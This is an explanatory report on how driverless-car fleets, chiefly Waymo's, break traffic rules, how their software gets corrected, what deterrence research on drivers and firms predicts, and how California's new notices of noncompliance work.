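# Sanctions on AI developers: which ones change how deployed systems behave

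## How driverless cars break traffic rules and how their software is changed

A driverless car uses sensors and software, together called its automated driving system, to drive with nobody at the wheel. The company that runs a fleet of these cars is the operator. Much of what the public knows about how these fleets misbehave comes from Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary that writes its own driving software and owns its cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put Waymo's fleet at 4,488 cars in November 2026.

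Driverless cars have broken traffic rules by passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes. In the United States, police can respond with a citation, which is a ticket for one alleged violation. A state agency can restrict or suspend the company's permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can press the company into a recall, a formal filing that names a safety defect and its remedy. Any software change is then up to the company's engineers, and some of the remedies available to them leave the driving model unchanged.

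### What the software does

Any automated driving system has three jobs, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer: perception (understanding the scene), prediction (forecasting how it will develop) and planning (choosing turns, acceleration and steering). At a junction, for example, the software has to detect a cyclist in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), predict that the cyclist will ride straight on, and plan a path that lets the cyclist pass first.

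Engineers once wrote much of this software by hand. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, programmers of early systems decided what the software should record about each nearby vehicle, such as its type or speed. Today such choices mostly result from training, which uses examples to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large learned parts. One combines sensor data to identify objects quickly enough for split-second reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third, a decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car.

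Some written rules remain around these models, though outsiders can't easily tell how many. Waymo runs a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path and can block it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says this layer tests paths against hard physical limits and traffic laws, but also calls it AI-based, so it presumably combines written rules with a model. The cars also store detailed maps, which the software uses as one more input. Tesla, by contrast, replaced its older code with a model trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decision, and the British startup Wayve trains a single model for the whole task. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on one such model introduces risks. Understanding AI suggests that the two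 approaches probably differ less than either side admits.

An outsider cannot tell from a violation alone which part failed, though company filings help somewhat. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into freeway construction zones without recognizing them, which is a failure of perception. Waymo said a later set of events near San Francisco might also have happened because the software ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the construction zone. That would be a fault of priorities, which can occur even when the car recognizes the zone.

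Errors in ordinary code can also cause crashes. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes a 2021 crash of a test car from the developer Pony.ai. Tiny rounding discrepancies led a diagnostic function to register a false location error, a fault that more training data would not have fixed. The driving system shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

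When the software cannot resolve a scene, the car can send a question to a remote worker. This is called remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, staff answer specific requests but do not steer, and the software can reject their answers. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on letters to seven companies and describes much the same arrangement across the industry, except that Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in, so outsiders cannot work out how much of a fleet's good or bad conduct is due to remote staff.

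Advice from remote staff can also cause a violation. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading students. It prompted remote staff to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, also reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The companies had assured Senator Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That assurance was meant to cover cases like this one, but a single incident does not show how often it fails.

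Operating limits, known in the industry as the operational design domain, specify the roads, areas, weather and hours in which the software may drive. Engineers class Waymo's cars as Level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning that the system does all of the driving but only within such limits. A company can change the limits in hours without changing a model.

### One release, one driver

Cars in a driverless fleet run the same software release, so a fault in the release affects every car. Human drivers make their mistakes separately, so if one misreads a school bus, other drivers are no more likely to do the same.

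In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behavior behind its December 2025 school-bus recall to a single software release dated August 20, 2025, which it had broadly deployed by mid-September. The release was on 3,067 cars, and Waymo reported that 100% of them had the defect. It had given the same percentage for 444 cars in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), where it also defined the faulty group by software release. The figure counts cars that carried the fault, whether or not they misbehaved. In the school-bus case, most will not have met a loading bus under the conditions that triggered the fault, and Waymo knew of 12 citations tied to the problem.

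When many driverless cars meet the triggering situation at once, they behave as a group in ways human drivers do not. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars entered freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, the company reported in the NHTSA construction-zone filing. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly paper.

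Because the cars in a fleet share software, a correction reaches all of them about as easily as the fault did. But an updated system may perform differently from its predecessor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) points out, so miles driven safely on last month's release are weaker evidence about the safety of this month's.

### From a violation to changed behavior

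After a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, someone has to detect the behavior, diagnose its cause, change the software, validate the change, deploy it to the fleet, and check on the road that it worked. The NHTSA school-bus filing gives dates for most of these steps.

On September 22, 2025, Waymo's field monitoring detected one of its cars slowing to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then moving off with the stop arm still out. No police officer had written a citation. Waymo also has an automated critic, a model that scans driving logs for poor or unlawful driving, and takes reports from riders and local communities. Regulators have more limited sources. NHTSA opened its own investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, based on one media report from Atlanta.

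Waymo's engineers, who were investigating a rising rate of such events, did not find the cause until some time in October. The software had long included a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and the feature had not caused this behavior before. The August release changed how the system predicted what other road users intended. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction to the bus, and the old feature moved the car on.

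On October 30, Waymo's internal safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo said the fix passed validation but gave no details. The company says it generally tests changes in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car, and releases them once a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. It updated its cars between November 5 and November 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known event.

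The last step is to check whether the violation recurs after the fix, and its results are what outsiders most need and least often get. Ideally someone would measure how often a car that meets a loading school bus drives on, since a raw count can rise merely because the fleet has grown. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. That does not prove that the October diagnosis was wrong, because the same violation can have more than one cause. The Austin car of January 12 also passed its bus after the fix, and in that case a person had supplied a wrong answer.

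### Five kinds of change

The "change" in the third step can be any of five things, alone or together.

1. Retraining alters the model's learned parameters with new data or new training signals. If cars were passing cyclists too closely, engineers could train the model on examples of wider passes.
2. A rule change alters hand-written logic or priorities around the model and leaves its parameters alone. Waymo's school-bus remedy, which stopped the software from putting the avoidance of obstruction above staying still for the bus, reads like one.
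3. A map update corrects the stored map. After a car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, Waymo added hard road edges between such poles and the drivable surface, along with a software change, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024).
4. Tighter operating limits keep the car away from the situation. In April 2026 a Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road, slowed, and carried on into it; NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) has the company restricting service that same day at times and places prone to flooding.
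5. A new procedure for remote staff changes what people tell the car. An operator could, for instance, require a second agent to confirm any "No" about a school bus.

Of the five kinds of change, only retraining alters what the model has learned. A fleet kept off flooded roads, for example, is no better at judging floodwater, and the old behavior can return if the company lifts the limit before it fixes the underlying problem. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in November 2026 is a similar limit. Rivers describes it as a temporary remedy while the company works out how its cars should handle closed lanes.

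These kinds of software change are not ranked by merit. A written priority that always holds may be better than a learned tendency that usually does. The limits on flooded roads took hours, while the school-bus fix took weeks. Retraining is also risky because a model that improves at one thing can get worse at another, so validation has to cover more than the behavior that prompted the change.

The public record rarely shows which kind of change a company made. Waymo did not state in any of the four filings on school buses, construction zones, the utility pole and floods whether it had retrained a model. The construction-zone remedy included better recognition of such zones, and since recognition is largely learned, retraining seems likely. But the remedy also reordered priorities, lowered speeds, improved the handling of pre-planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help, so there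 is little evidence for crediting the result to any one of these changes. Waymo describes a standing cycle in which it turns flagged driving into training data, so some retraining probably happens whether or not an authority has complained.

### Who can sanction whom

In the United States, the federal regulator, NHTSA, sets vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls, while the states license drivers and write and enforce traffic law. When a federal standard covers an aspect of vehicle performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical, according to the Congressional Research Service. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures* goes further and urges states to leave regulation of the design and performance of driving software entirely to the federal government.

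Federal regulators, however, mostly act after vehicles are on the road. The government does not approve vehicles before sale; manufacturers certify their own, as NHTSA has pointed out. The only rule on automated vehicles that the agency had finalised by March 2026 covers occupant protection in a crash, not how the software should drive. NHTSA relies on its power over defects to regulate driving behavior.

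States act earlier, through permits. California requires companies to get a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before they test or deploy driverless cars, and until 2026 the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke that permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026) announced narrower sanctions, including caps on fleet size and limits on location, speed and weather. Cities have less power. When San Francisco's transportation authority objected to Waymo's expansion in January 2023, it had to ask a state commission to refuse it. The new California rules do let local emergency officials order cars out of an emergency zone. According to Education Week (2026), police departments in Austin and Atlanta have issued citations to Waymo itself.

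When a human driver passes a school bus with its stop arm out, the driver has committed an offence, whereas bad brakes are a defect in the car. If software is driving, passing the bus is both an offence and a defect. In its school-bus investigation, NHTSA uses a form meant for faulty vehicles and lists the problem under review as "traffic safety violations".

Traffic law has had more trouble adjusting because it places duties on drivers. The Texas statute on school buses, for example, makes it a violation for a driver to fail to stop. Tickets work on people because they have to pay fines and lose their licenses after enough violations, but an empty car has no one in it to pay and its software has no license. Wisconsin DOT's *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a state question-and-answer page, lists who licenses the automation in a self-driving car as "undetermined". AAMVA's *Guidelines for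 Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems*, from the association of motor-vehicle administrators, has a section on approving the system itself "as the Driver". California instead lets police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, a written report of the alleged violation that carries no fine.

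## What deterrence theory predicts, and what studies of drivers and firms found

A notice of noncompliance costs a company nothing, a traffic ticket costs it a little, and a permit suspension can shut down its business. Economists typically explain why such differences should matter by comparing what a violation is worth to the violator with what the penalty costs on average.

### The deterrence formula

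Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, did without any theory of criminal character. On Becker's account people break a law when they expect to get more out of it than out of other uses of their time and money, and this applies to traffic violations as well as to robbery. Suppose that an offence brings a gain Y, that the chance of conviction is p, and that the punishment is as bad as losing f dollars. The offender's expected utility, meaning satisfaction averaged over the possible outcomes, is then

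EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction. Raising either p or f makes the offence less attractive. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, only the product of the two matters, so a certain fine of $300 deters exactly as well as a one-in-ten chance of a $3,000 fine. In short, a penalty deters when its size times the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain from the violation.

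Judges had long believed that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity does. In Becker's model that can only be true if offenders enjoy risk, and he thought the crime figures of the time suggested that they do. Studies of speeding drivers have since suggested a simpler explanation, which is that many people don't know how likely they are to be caught until they get a ticket.

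*Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey of the work that followed Becker, sets the right fine for a fixed chance of detection at the harm divided by that chance, or h/p. If a violation does $1,000 of harm on average and police catch one in ten, the fine should be $10,000, so that the violator pays $1,000 per violation on average. Real penalties on companies tend to be lower than this. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) notes that corporate offenders generally run a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm.

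Some of Polinsky and Shavell's refinements apply directly to traffic enforcement. Deterrence weakens when a guilty party escapes a penalty, and also when an innocent one has to pay, because that lowers the reward for complying. If the chances of these two errors are a and c, the effective penalty falls from pf (the chance of detection times the fine) to (1 − a − c)pf, so errors of 10% each reduce a fine's deterrent effect by a fifth. Authorities can also penalize a dangerous act itself or wait until it causes an injury. A ticket for passing a stopped school bus penalizes the act. It can be much smaller than a penalty for hitting a child and still deter as well, because most such acts hurt nobody and the driver pays for every one that police catch.

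### The same formula for a fleet

A driverless car does not weigh up a fine as it approaches a school bus. Any weighing takes place at the company, when managers decide whether to release a version of the software and, later, whether to spend money on correcting it. For them the formula becomes: fix the behavior if

n × p × f + L > E + S

Here n is the number of violations the fix would prevent over some period, p is the share of them that would end in a citation, and f is the fine. L is the other losses the company expects to avoid, such as permit restrictions, lawsuits and lost riders. E is the cost of engineering and testing. S is the cost of making the service slower or more cautious, which continues for as long as the fix stays in place. For example, trips take longer if the car waits longer whenever it is unsure about a bus.

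The following figures are invented, apart from the arithmetic. They describe a company that expects 20 citations a year for one kind of violation.

| Item | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | $6,000 a year | 20 citations at $300 each |
| Engineering and testing | $250,000 | One fix, including validation |
| Slower service | $150,000 a year | Fares lost to more cautious driving |
| Ban from one class of road | $40,000 a day | 2,000 lost rides at $20 each |

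The fix costs $400,000 in its first year, and the citations total 1.5% of that. Fines alone would justify the fix only if each citation cost $20,000 or the company received more than 1,300 of them. The road ban costs as much as the fix after ten days, though the company's true loss would be somewhat smaller because the ban also saves some running costs. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed numbers. If the fix cost a tenth as much, the citations would still total less than that, while one day of the ban would be enough to match it.

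The ban's effect depends on how it ends, though. If it lasts until the company has corrected the behavior, every day of delay costs another $40,000. If it lasts 30 days whatever the company does, correcting the behavior sooner saves no money, and the only reason left to do it is to avoid another ban.

Suppose the authorities instead used Polinsky and Shavell's formula. If the 20 citations represent 200 violations, each doing $1,000 of harm, the fine would be $10,000 per citation. The company would owe $200,000, which equals the harm done but is only half the cost of the fix, so it would pay and carry on. In the model, this is the efficient outcome. But legislators who made it illegal to pass a loading school bus presumably wanted to prevent it even when prevention costs more than the harm. The formula is useful for predicting what a company will do, but somebody has to decide first whether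 the aim is to charge for the violation or to stop it.

Flat fines should work better on large fleets than on small ones. A fleet with ten times as many cars would receive roughly ten times as many citations, but the engineering would cost about the same because one release reaches every car. However, the cost of slower service also grows with the fleet.

The formula also leaves open whether the company will choose retraining, a rule change or tighter operating limits. A company that cares only about cost will take whichever remedy removes enough of the expected penalty for the least money. Polinsky and Shavell point out that drivers decide how many miles to drive as well as how carefully. An operator can likewise cut its fines by keeping cars away from schools at pick-up time.

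### Four ways a sanction can work

Deterrence, the threat of a future loss, is only one route from a sanction to different behavior on the road.

A sanction can prevent operation, which economists call incapacitation. Polinsky and Shavell give as examples a driver who loses a license and a business that loses the right to operate in a market. To deter, a fine has to rise as detection becomes less likely, but the case for keeping a dangerous party off the road depends only on the harm avoided and the cost of keeping it off. Incapacitation also doesn't require anyone to learn anything, since a parked car cannot pass a school bus even if its software is still faulty.

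Sanctions can also give companies information. Simpson and colleagues observe that inspections and warning letters show companies where they are out of compliance. A citation does the same on a smaller scale by giving the time, place and a description of what the car did. A $300 ticket that is too small to deter a company may still alert its engineers to an event that their own monitoring missed.

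Finally, an authority can order the company to change a specific behavior, with further penalties if it does not. This prevents the company from simply choosing the cheapest remedy, but the authority has to know what a good correction looks like. Polinsky and Shavell raise a similar difficulty with fault-based liability, where the enforcer has to work out what proper conduct would have been, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm.

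Most real sanctions combine several of these. A suspension that lasts until the regulator is satisfied prevents operation, threatens further losses and may in effect compel a correction. This makes before-and-after figures hard to interpret. Violations fall to zero during a suspension because the cars are off the road, so only their behavior after they return can show whether the software has changed.

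### Escalating sanctions and candid reporting

The best-known account of the order in which regulators should use their tools is Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, which describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most regulation should take place, the regulator tries persuasion. Above that come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a license and, at the top, permanent revocation. The regulator starts at the base, moves up only when the company fails to respond, and moves back down when it cooperates. Persuasion takes few resources and is often sufficient. It also works better when both sides know that the regulator can put the company out of business.

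A regulator that has only the most severe sanctions, those at the top of the pyramid, is in a weak position, because few violations justify closing a company and a threat to do so over a minor one is not believable. California's DMV was close to that position until its 2026 rules added some intermediate sanctions.

An authority applying the pyramid to a fleet needs to define repeat offences carefully. A person who passes a second school bus has had a chance to learn from the first ticket, but a fleet may pass a second bus an hour after the first, before any engineer could have diagnosed the fault. Escalating on the raw number of violations would mostly penalize the company for having many cars. It would make more sense to escalate when violations continue after the company has had a reasonable time to correct them, or after it says it has corrected them.

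Heavy penalties can lead companies to disclose less. If an undisclosed violation has a one-in-ten chance of drawing a $10,000 fine, staying silent costs $1,000 on average. A company that would pay the full $10,000 after reporting the violation therefore has a strong reason not to report it, and a larger fine widens the gap. Polinsky and Shavell propose setting the fine for self-reported violations just below the expected cost of silence, say at $950. This barely weakens deterrence, and the authority saves the cost of finding the violation and can limit the damage sooner.

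The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen warned in 1994 that a company fined for every offence it uncovers may stop looking. This would be serious for driverless cars, because the operator's logs record far more than any police officer sees. An authority can counter it with a separate, larger penalty for concealment. Polinsky and Shavell derive a penalty for people who hide assets to avoid a fine, equal to the original fine divided by the chance of an audit, and the same reasoning would apply to a hidden incident. The argument that fear of penalties leads companies to withhold information rests more on theory than on measurement. Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, gave regulators an incomplete account of a 2023 crash, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

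### What tickets and suspensions do to human drivers

To measure the effect of a speeding ticket, researchers need to compare ticketed drivers with similar drivers who were not ticketed. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, made this comparison in Ricany, a commuter town outside Prague. Five camera zones there recorded 26 million rides by more than 1.3 million cars between 2014 and 2018, including rides within the speed limit. Police sent tickets only to cars at least 14 kilometers per hour over the limit, a cutoff they never announced. Cars just above and just below the cutoff should therefore have had similar drivers, so any later difference between them is probably due to the ticket.

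After a ticket, the share of rides above the speed limit fell from 30% to 20%, and the chance of committing another ticketable offence dropped by 70%. A second analysis followed the same cars before and after their tickets arrived. Drivers slowed down immediately, and the effect had not faded two years later.

On a strict reading of Becker, this should not have happened. The fines did not rise for repeat offenders, the tickets put no one's license at risk, and insurers never heard about them, so a fully informed driver would have treated the ticket as money already lost and driven as before. Dušek and Traxler concluded that drivers were learning that somebody enforced the limit. They did not learn much detail, since most slowed to just under the legal limit rather than just under the secret cutoff.

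The size of the fine mattered much less. At 23 kilometers per hour over the limit, the fine rose from about $40 to about $85. On average, Dušek and Traxler found no statistically significant extra effect from the larger fine, though they did find one in conditions that favor speeding. In a later paper, they found similar declines in speeding after prompt and delayed tickets, with no robust difference between the two, contrary to what the experts they surveyed had expected.

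Fine size appears to matter somewhat more in data from other countries. Gonçalves and Mello (2023), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, studied 1.69 million speeding citations from the Florida Highway Patrol. Officers often reduce the fine by writing down a lower speed than they measured, and some do this far more than others. Gonçalves and Mello compared drivers stopped by strict and lenient officers on the same beat and shift, and estimated that a $125 increase in the fine lowered the chance of another traffic offence within a year by 1.6 percentage points. Raising a fine by 10% cut reoffending by about 0.7%. The effect on speeding offences was nearly twice that, and the effect on crashes was smaller. Officers tended to give the full fine to the drivers most likely to reoffend, who responded to it least.

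In Finland, speeding fines jump in size and begin to depend on income once a driver exceeds the limit by more than 20 kilometers per hour. Kaila (2022), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found that drivers did not keep their speed just below that threshold, as offenders who weighed the penalty would. Drivers who received the larger fines reoffended less afterwards, but only for a short time.

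License suspensions are harder to study because they usually go to the worst drivers. Gehrsitz (2017), in *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism*, got around this by using a German rule with a sharp cutoff. Drivers who commit a second serious speeding offence within 365 days of the first penalty taking legal effect should lose their license for a month, while those who do so after that should normally keep it. Of 31,400 drivers on either side of the cutoff, about three quarters of those inside it lost their licenses, against 1.7% of those outside. Gehrsitz estimated that the suspension itself cut the chance of reoffending within a year by about 20%. He followed suspended drivers for an extra month to make up for their month off the road, so the result reflects how they drove after getting their licenses back.

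The 20% and the Czech 70% are not comparable. The German drivers were persistent speeders with at least two serious offences each, and nearly all of them received fines and penalty points whether or not they lost their licenses. Gehrsitz therefore measured the additional effect of a suspension. Dušek and Traxler measured the effect of a ticket compared with no penalty, mostly on ordinary commuters.

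Speed cameras in New York City have caught some vehicles again and again, and a flat fine is the only consequence. Each violation costs $50, however fast the car was going and however many violations it already has. None counts toward a license suspension, although a driver who got four speeding tickets from police officers within 18 months would lose the license. In *Super Speeders*, Moran searched ten years of camera records for vehicles with at least 100 violations in a single fiscal year. There were none before 2020 and 186 in 2023, including one with 373. These vehicles had an average of about $11,000 in unpaid fines.

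Moran had no comparison group, and the city was adding cameras and hours throughout, so the growth in numbers does not measure the fine's effect. The start of the trend also coincided with the pandemic. When the cameras began running around the clock in August 2022, violations per camera-hour fell by a third overall but rose sharply among the extreme offenders. A flat fine evidently restrains many drivers but has no effect on a few, partly because they do not pay it.

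### What inspections and penalties do to firms

Companies, unlike commuters, have managers, budgets and lawyers, so studies of firms ought to be more relevant to a driverless fleet. The best experimental evidence concerns workplace safety. California's regulator selects some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected sites relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1% to 17.7%. Injury costs fell by 26%, though that estimate is less precise. The researchers found no sign that the improvement led to lost jobs or sales.

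An inspector can point out hazards, impose penalties for them and leave managers expecting another visit. Comparing inspected with uninspected sites measures the combined effect of all three, so the experiment shows that inspections made workplaces safer but does not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the threat.

Reviews of the wider literature find only modest support for penalties on their own. Simpson and colleagues gathered 265 studies of laws, inspections, punishments and warnings aimed at corporate crime. Punitive sanctions tended to be associated with less offending, but few of the effects were statistically significant, and offending rose with some kinds of intervention. Studies with weaker designs, such as those without a control group or statistical controls, were more likely to show a benefit. A company's improvement after a fine is therefore weak evidence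 that the fine worked when nobody knows what the company would have done without it.

*What Works?*, a later analysis by Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) of 80 effect estimates from 58 studies, found that combinations of measures deterred individuals and companies most consistently. Of the single approaches, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, had a significant effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommended regular inspections with some cooperative or educational element, and compared the success of mixed strategies to Braithwaite's responsive regulation. This is encouraging for the pyramid, but studies of several measures at once do not show that starting gently and escalating works better than applying all of them from the start.

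Penalties may also look weak in these reviews because companies rarely get caught and pay little when they do. Becker's formula predicts little deterrence under those conditions, so the reviews do not show that companies would ignore a large and likely penalty.

### When a fine becomes a price

In one well-known experiment, fining parents for collecting their children late made them late more often. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pickups at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six randomly selected centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four changed nothing.

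Late pick-ups at the six centers with the fine rose from an average of 8 a week per center in the first four weeks, before the fine, to about 16 while it was in force. The average at the other four centers stayed close to 10. When the six centers dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, lateness did not come back down.

Most retellings attribute this to guilt. Parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the teacher's time into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini discussed several explanations, and the one they modeled most fully is based on what parents learned from the fine. The contract had specified no penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. They learned from the 10-shekel fine that the worst outcome was a small payment. They still knew this after the fine was removed,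 which would explain why lateness stayed high.

The limits of this well-known result are often overlooked. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness, and their sample of ten centers was small. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, recreated the situation in an online survey in which people said how late they expected to be. The fine reduced expected lateness, and the researchers saw no sign of the supposed shift in moral attitudes. But answers about an imaginary day-care center are weaker evidence than the behavior of real parents, so the survey casts doubt on how general the effect is without overturning the original finding.

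### Which results apply when the driver is software

The 70% drop in reoffending in Ricany came from drivers who got a ticket in the mail and changed how they drove. An automated driving system that passed a bus will run the same software after a ticket unless someone at the company changes it, so the Ricany result can't be used to predict how tickets will affect a fleet.

Police in Austin have compared how often human drivers and Waymo's cars reoffend, but the two are not equivalent, because a fleet meets many loading school buses every day and a person rarely meets one. A fleet could be more careful than most people at each bus and still get a second citation within the week.

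A company can learn about enforcement, as the Czech drivers did, but it will soon know all it can. It can use its logs to compare the violations it committed with the citations it received, so after a few months it may know the chance of getting caught better than the police do. After that, it can learn only about its own software from further citations.

The estimates of how drivers respond to larger fines don't carry over to large companies either. In Ricany the smaller fine was about 3.5% of an average monthly wage, and no ordinary traffic fine takes a comparable share of a large company's income. A company with a finance department might resemble Becker's calculating offender more closely than a commuter does. If so, it should ignore a $300 ticket but take a costly road ban very seriously. This prediction is reasonable, but none of these studies tests it.

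The findings on license suspensions partly apply to self-driving cars. A suspension prevents violations while it keeps cars off the road, whether a person or a program drives them. The lasting improvement that Gehrsitz measured depended on drivers remembering an unpleasant month. A company's managers may remember a suspension too, but their cars will drive differently afterwards only if the managers used the time to change the software. That change can last longer than a driver's resolve to do better, though a later release can undo it.

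Inspections look like the most transferable of these tools, since Levine and colleagues studied firms and counted injuries rather than paperwork. But software is harder to inspect than a workplace. An inspector can see a missing guard rail, but cannot tell by looking at a parked car whether its software will misjudge a school bus. That would require the company's logs, its test results or a way to run the software through chosen situations. Without any of these, an inspection could still worry the company, but the company would learn little from it.

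A car has no obvious counterpart to the guilt described in the day-care study, though employees may well feel it. The study's point about information does apply. A company that receives its first ticket for passing a school bus may fear losing its permit. If the twentieth ticket is also for $300 and nothing else has happened, its managers have learned that each violation costs $300.

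## Citations and notices issued to companies

As written in July 2024, California's Assembly Bill 1777, by Phil Ting of San Francisco, would have made manufacturers liable in traffic court for violations their cars committed while driving themselves. Writing for the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, Jasperson (2024) objected in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024* that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. When a person ignores a ticket, the state can suspend their license or take money from their wages, but neither clearly works on a manufacturer. The courts could be left with unpaid fines while the same fault produced more tickets. Jasperson also argued that traffic court is a poor way to alert a company to a malfunction, so dangerous cars would stay on the road longer.

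The council dropped its opposition that August, after legislators took the matter away from the courts. Under the final law, police send companies a notice of noncompliance instead, and the DMV decides how to respond. According to Land Line's *California governor signs into law rule on autonomous vehicle violations* (2024), the law gives the DMV more information for adjusting permits after repeated problems.

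Police have been able to issue these notices since July 1, 2026. Before then, they could cite only a licensed person for a moving violation. The Miami Herald's *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) describes a Waymo car that made an illegal U-turn in front of police officers in San Bruno in 2025.

### The notice step by step

The procedure begins when a police officer sees a driverless car apparently break the state Vehicle Code or a local traffic ordinance. Under the regulations, set out in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the officer records the alleged violation, its date, time and location, the license plate, and confirmation that the automated driving system was engaged. The company later copies the details into an electronic form. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Template* (2025) has fields for a description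 of the driving and for GPS coordinates to four decimal places, which is precise to about 11 meters.

If the officer has stopped the car, they leave a paper notice inside with the registration and insurance documents, or hand it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If the officer did not stop the car, they have 72 hours from the incident to send one copy to the company and another to the DMV.

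The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. An officer who reasonably believes that the driving put people at risk of injury can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The section on notices does not define receipt, and a notice left in an empty car could take a while to reach the company's staff. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to the industry, a company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked. The memo lists these penalties only for late reporting, not for the driving itself.

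The DMV can then ask for technical data, including the status of the car's sensors, its speed and acceleration, its braking and steering commands, its distance from other road users, and camera footage showing what the software was tracking. It can also ask for audio and video from the start of the police stop until the notice is delivered, a period that begins after the violation. The DMV may ask for earlier recordings, but the company might not have kept them. The regulations require companies to store at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision and keep it for three years, but the section on notices has no such requirement.

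After a notice of noncompliance, the DMV can also send the company a preliminary information notice. This notice can require the company to identify all incidents of the same type, explain what contributed to them, give the software version, and describe any measures to prevent a recurrence. The DMV could use the answers to check whether a violation continued after the release that was supposed to correct it. But the section does not require the DMV to request this information or to publish what it learns.

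The DMV has described possible consequences only in general terms. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told reporters that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behavior and that the department will review each incident. If the company can't correct the problem, or if violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit. A DMV statement in The Washington Times (2026) also mentions revocation. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that a severe violation could also lead to action.

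Under the statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a company that receives a notice can still contest whether the violation happened, and the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe. So the DMV would presumably need more than a large number of notices to justify restricting a permit.

### Gaps in the procedure

A California State Assembly paper for a June 2026 hearing pointed out that a notice has no set penalty and that it was unclear what the DMV would do after receiving one. Officers must send the DMV a copy if they haven't stopped the car, but after a traffic stop the DMV relies on the company to report its own violation. The paper warned, slightly too broadly, that police don't have to send the DMV a copy and have no clear way to check that the company has done so.

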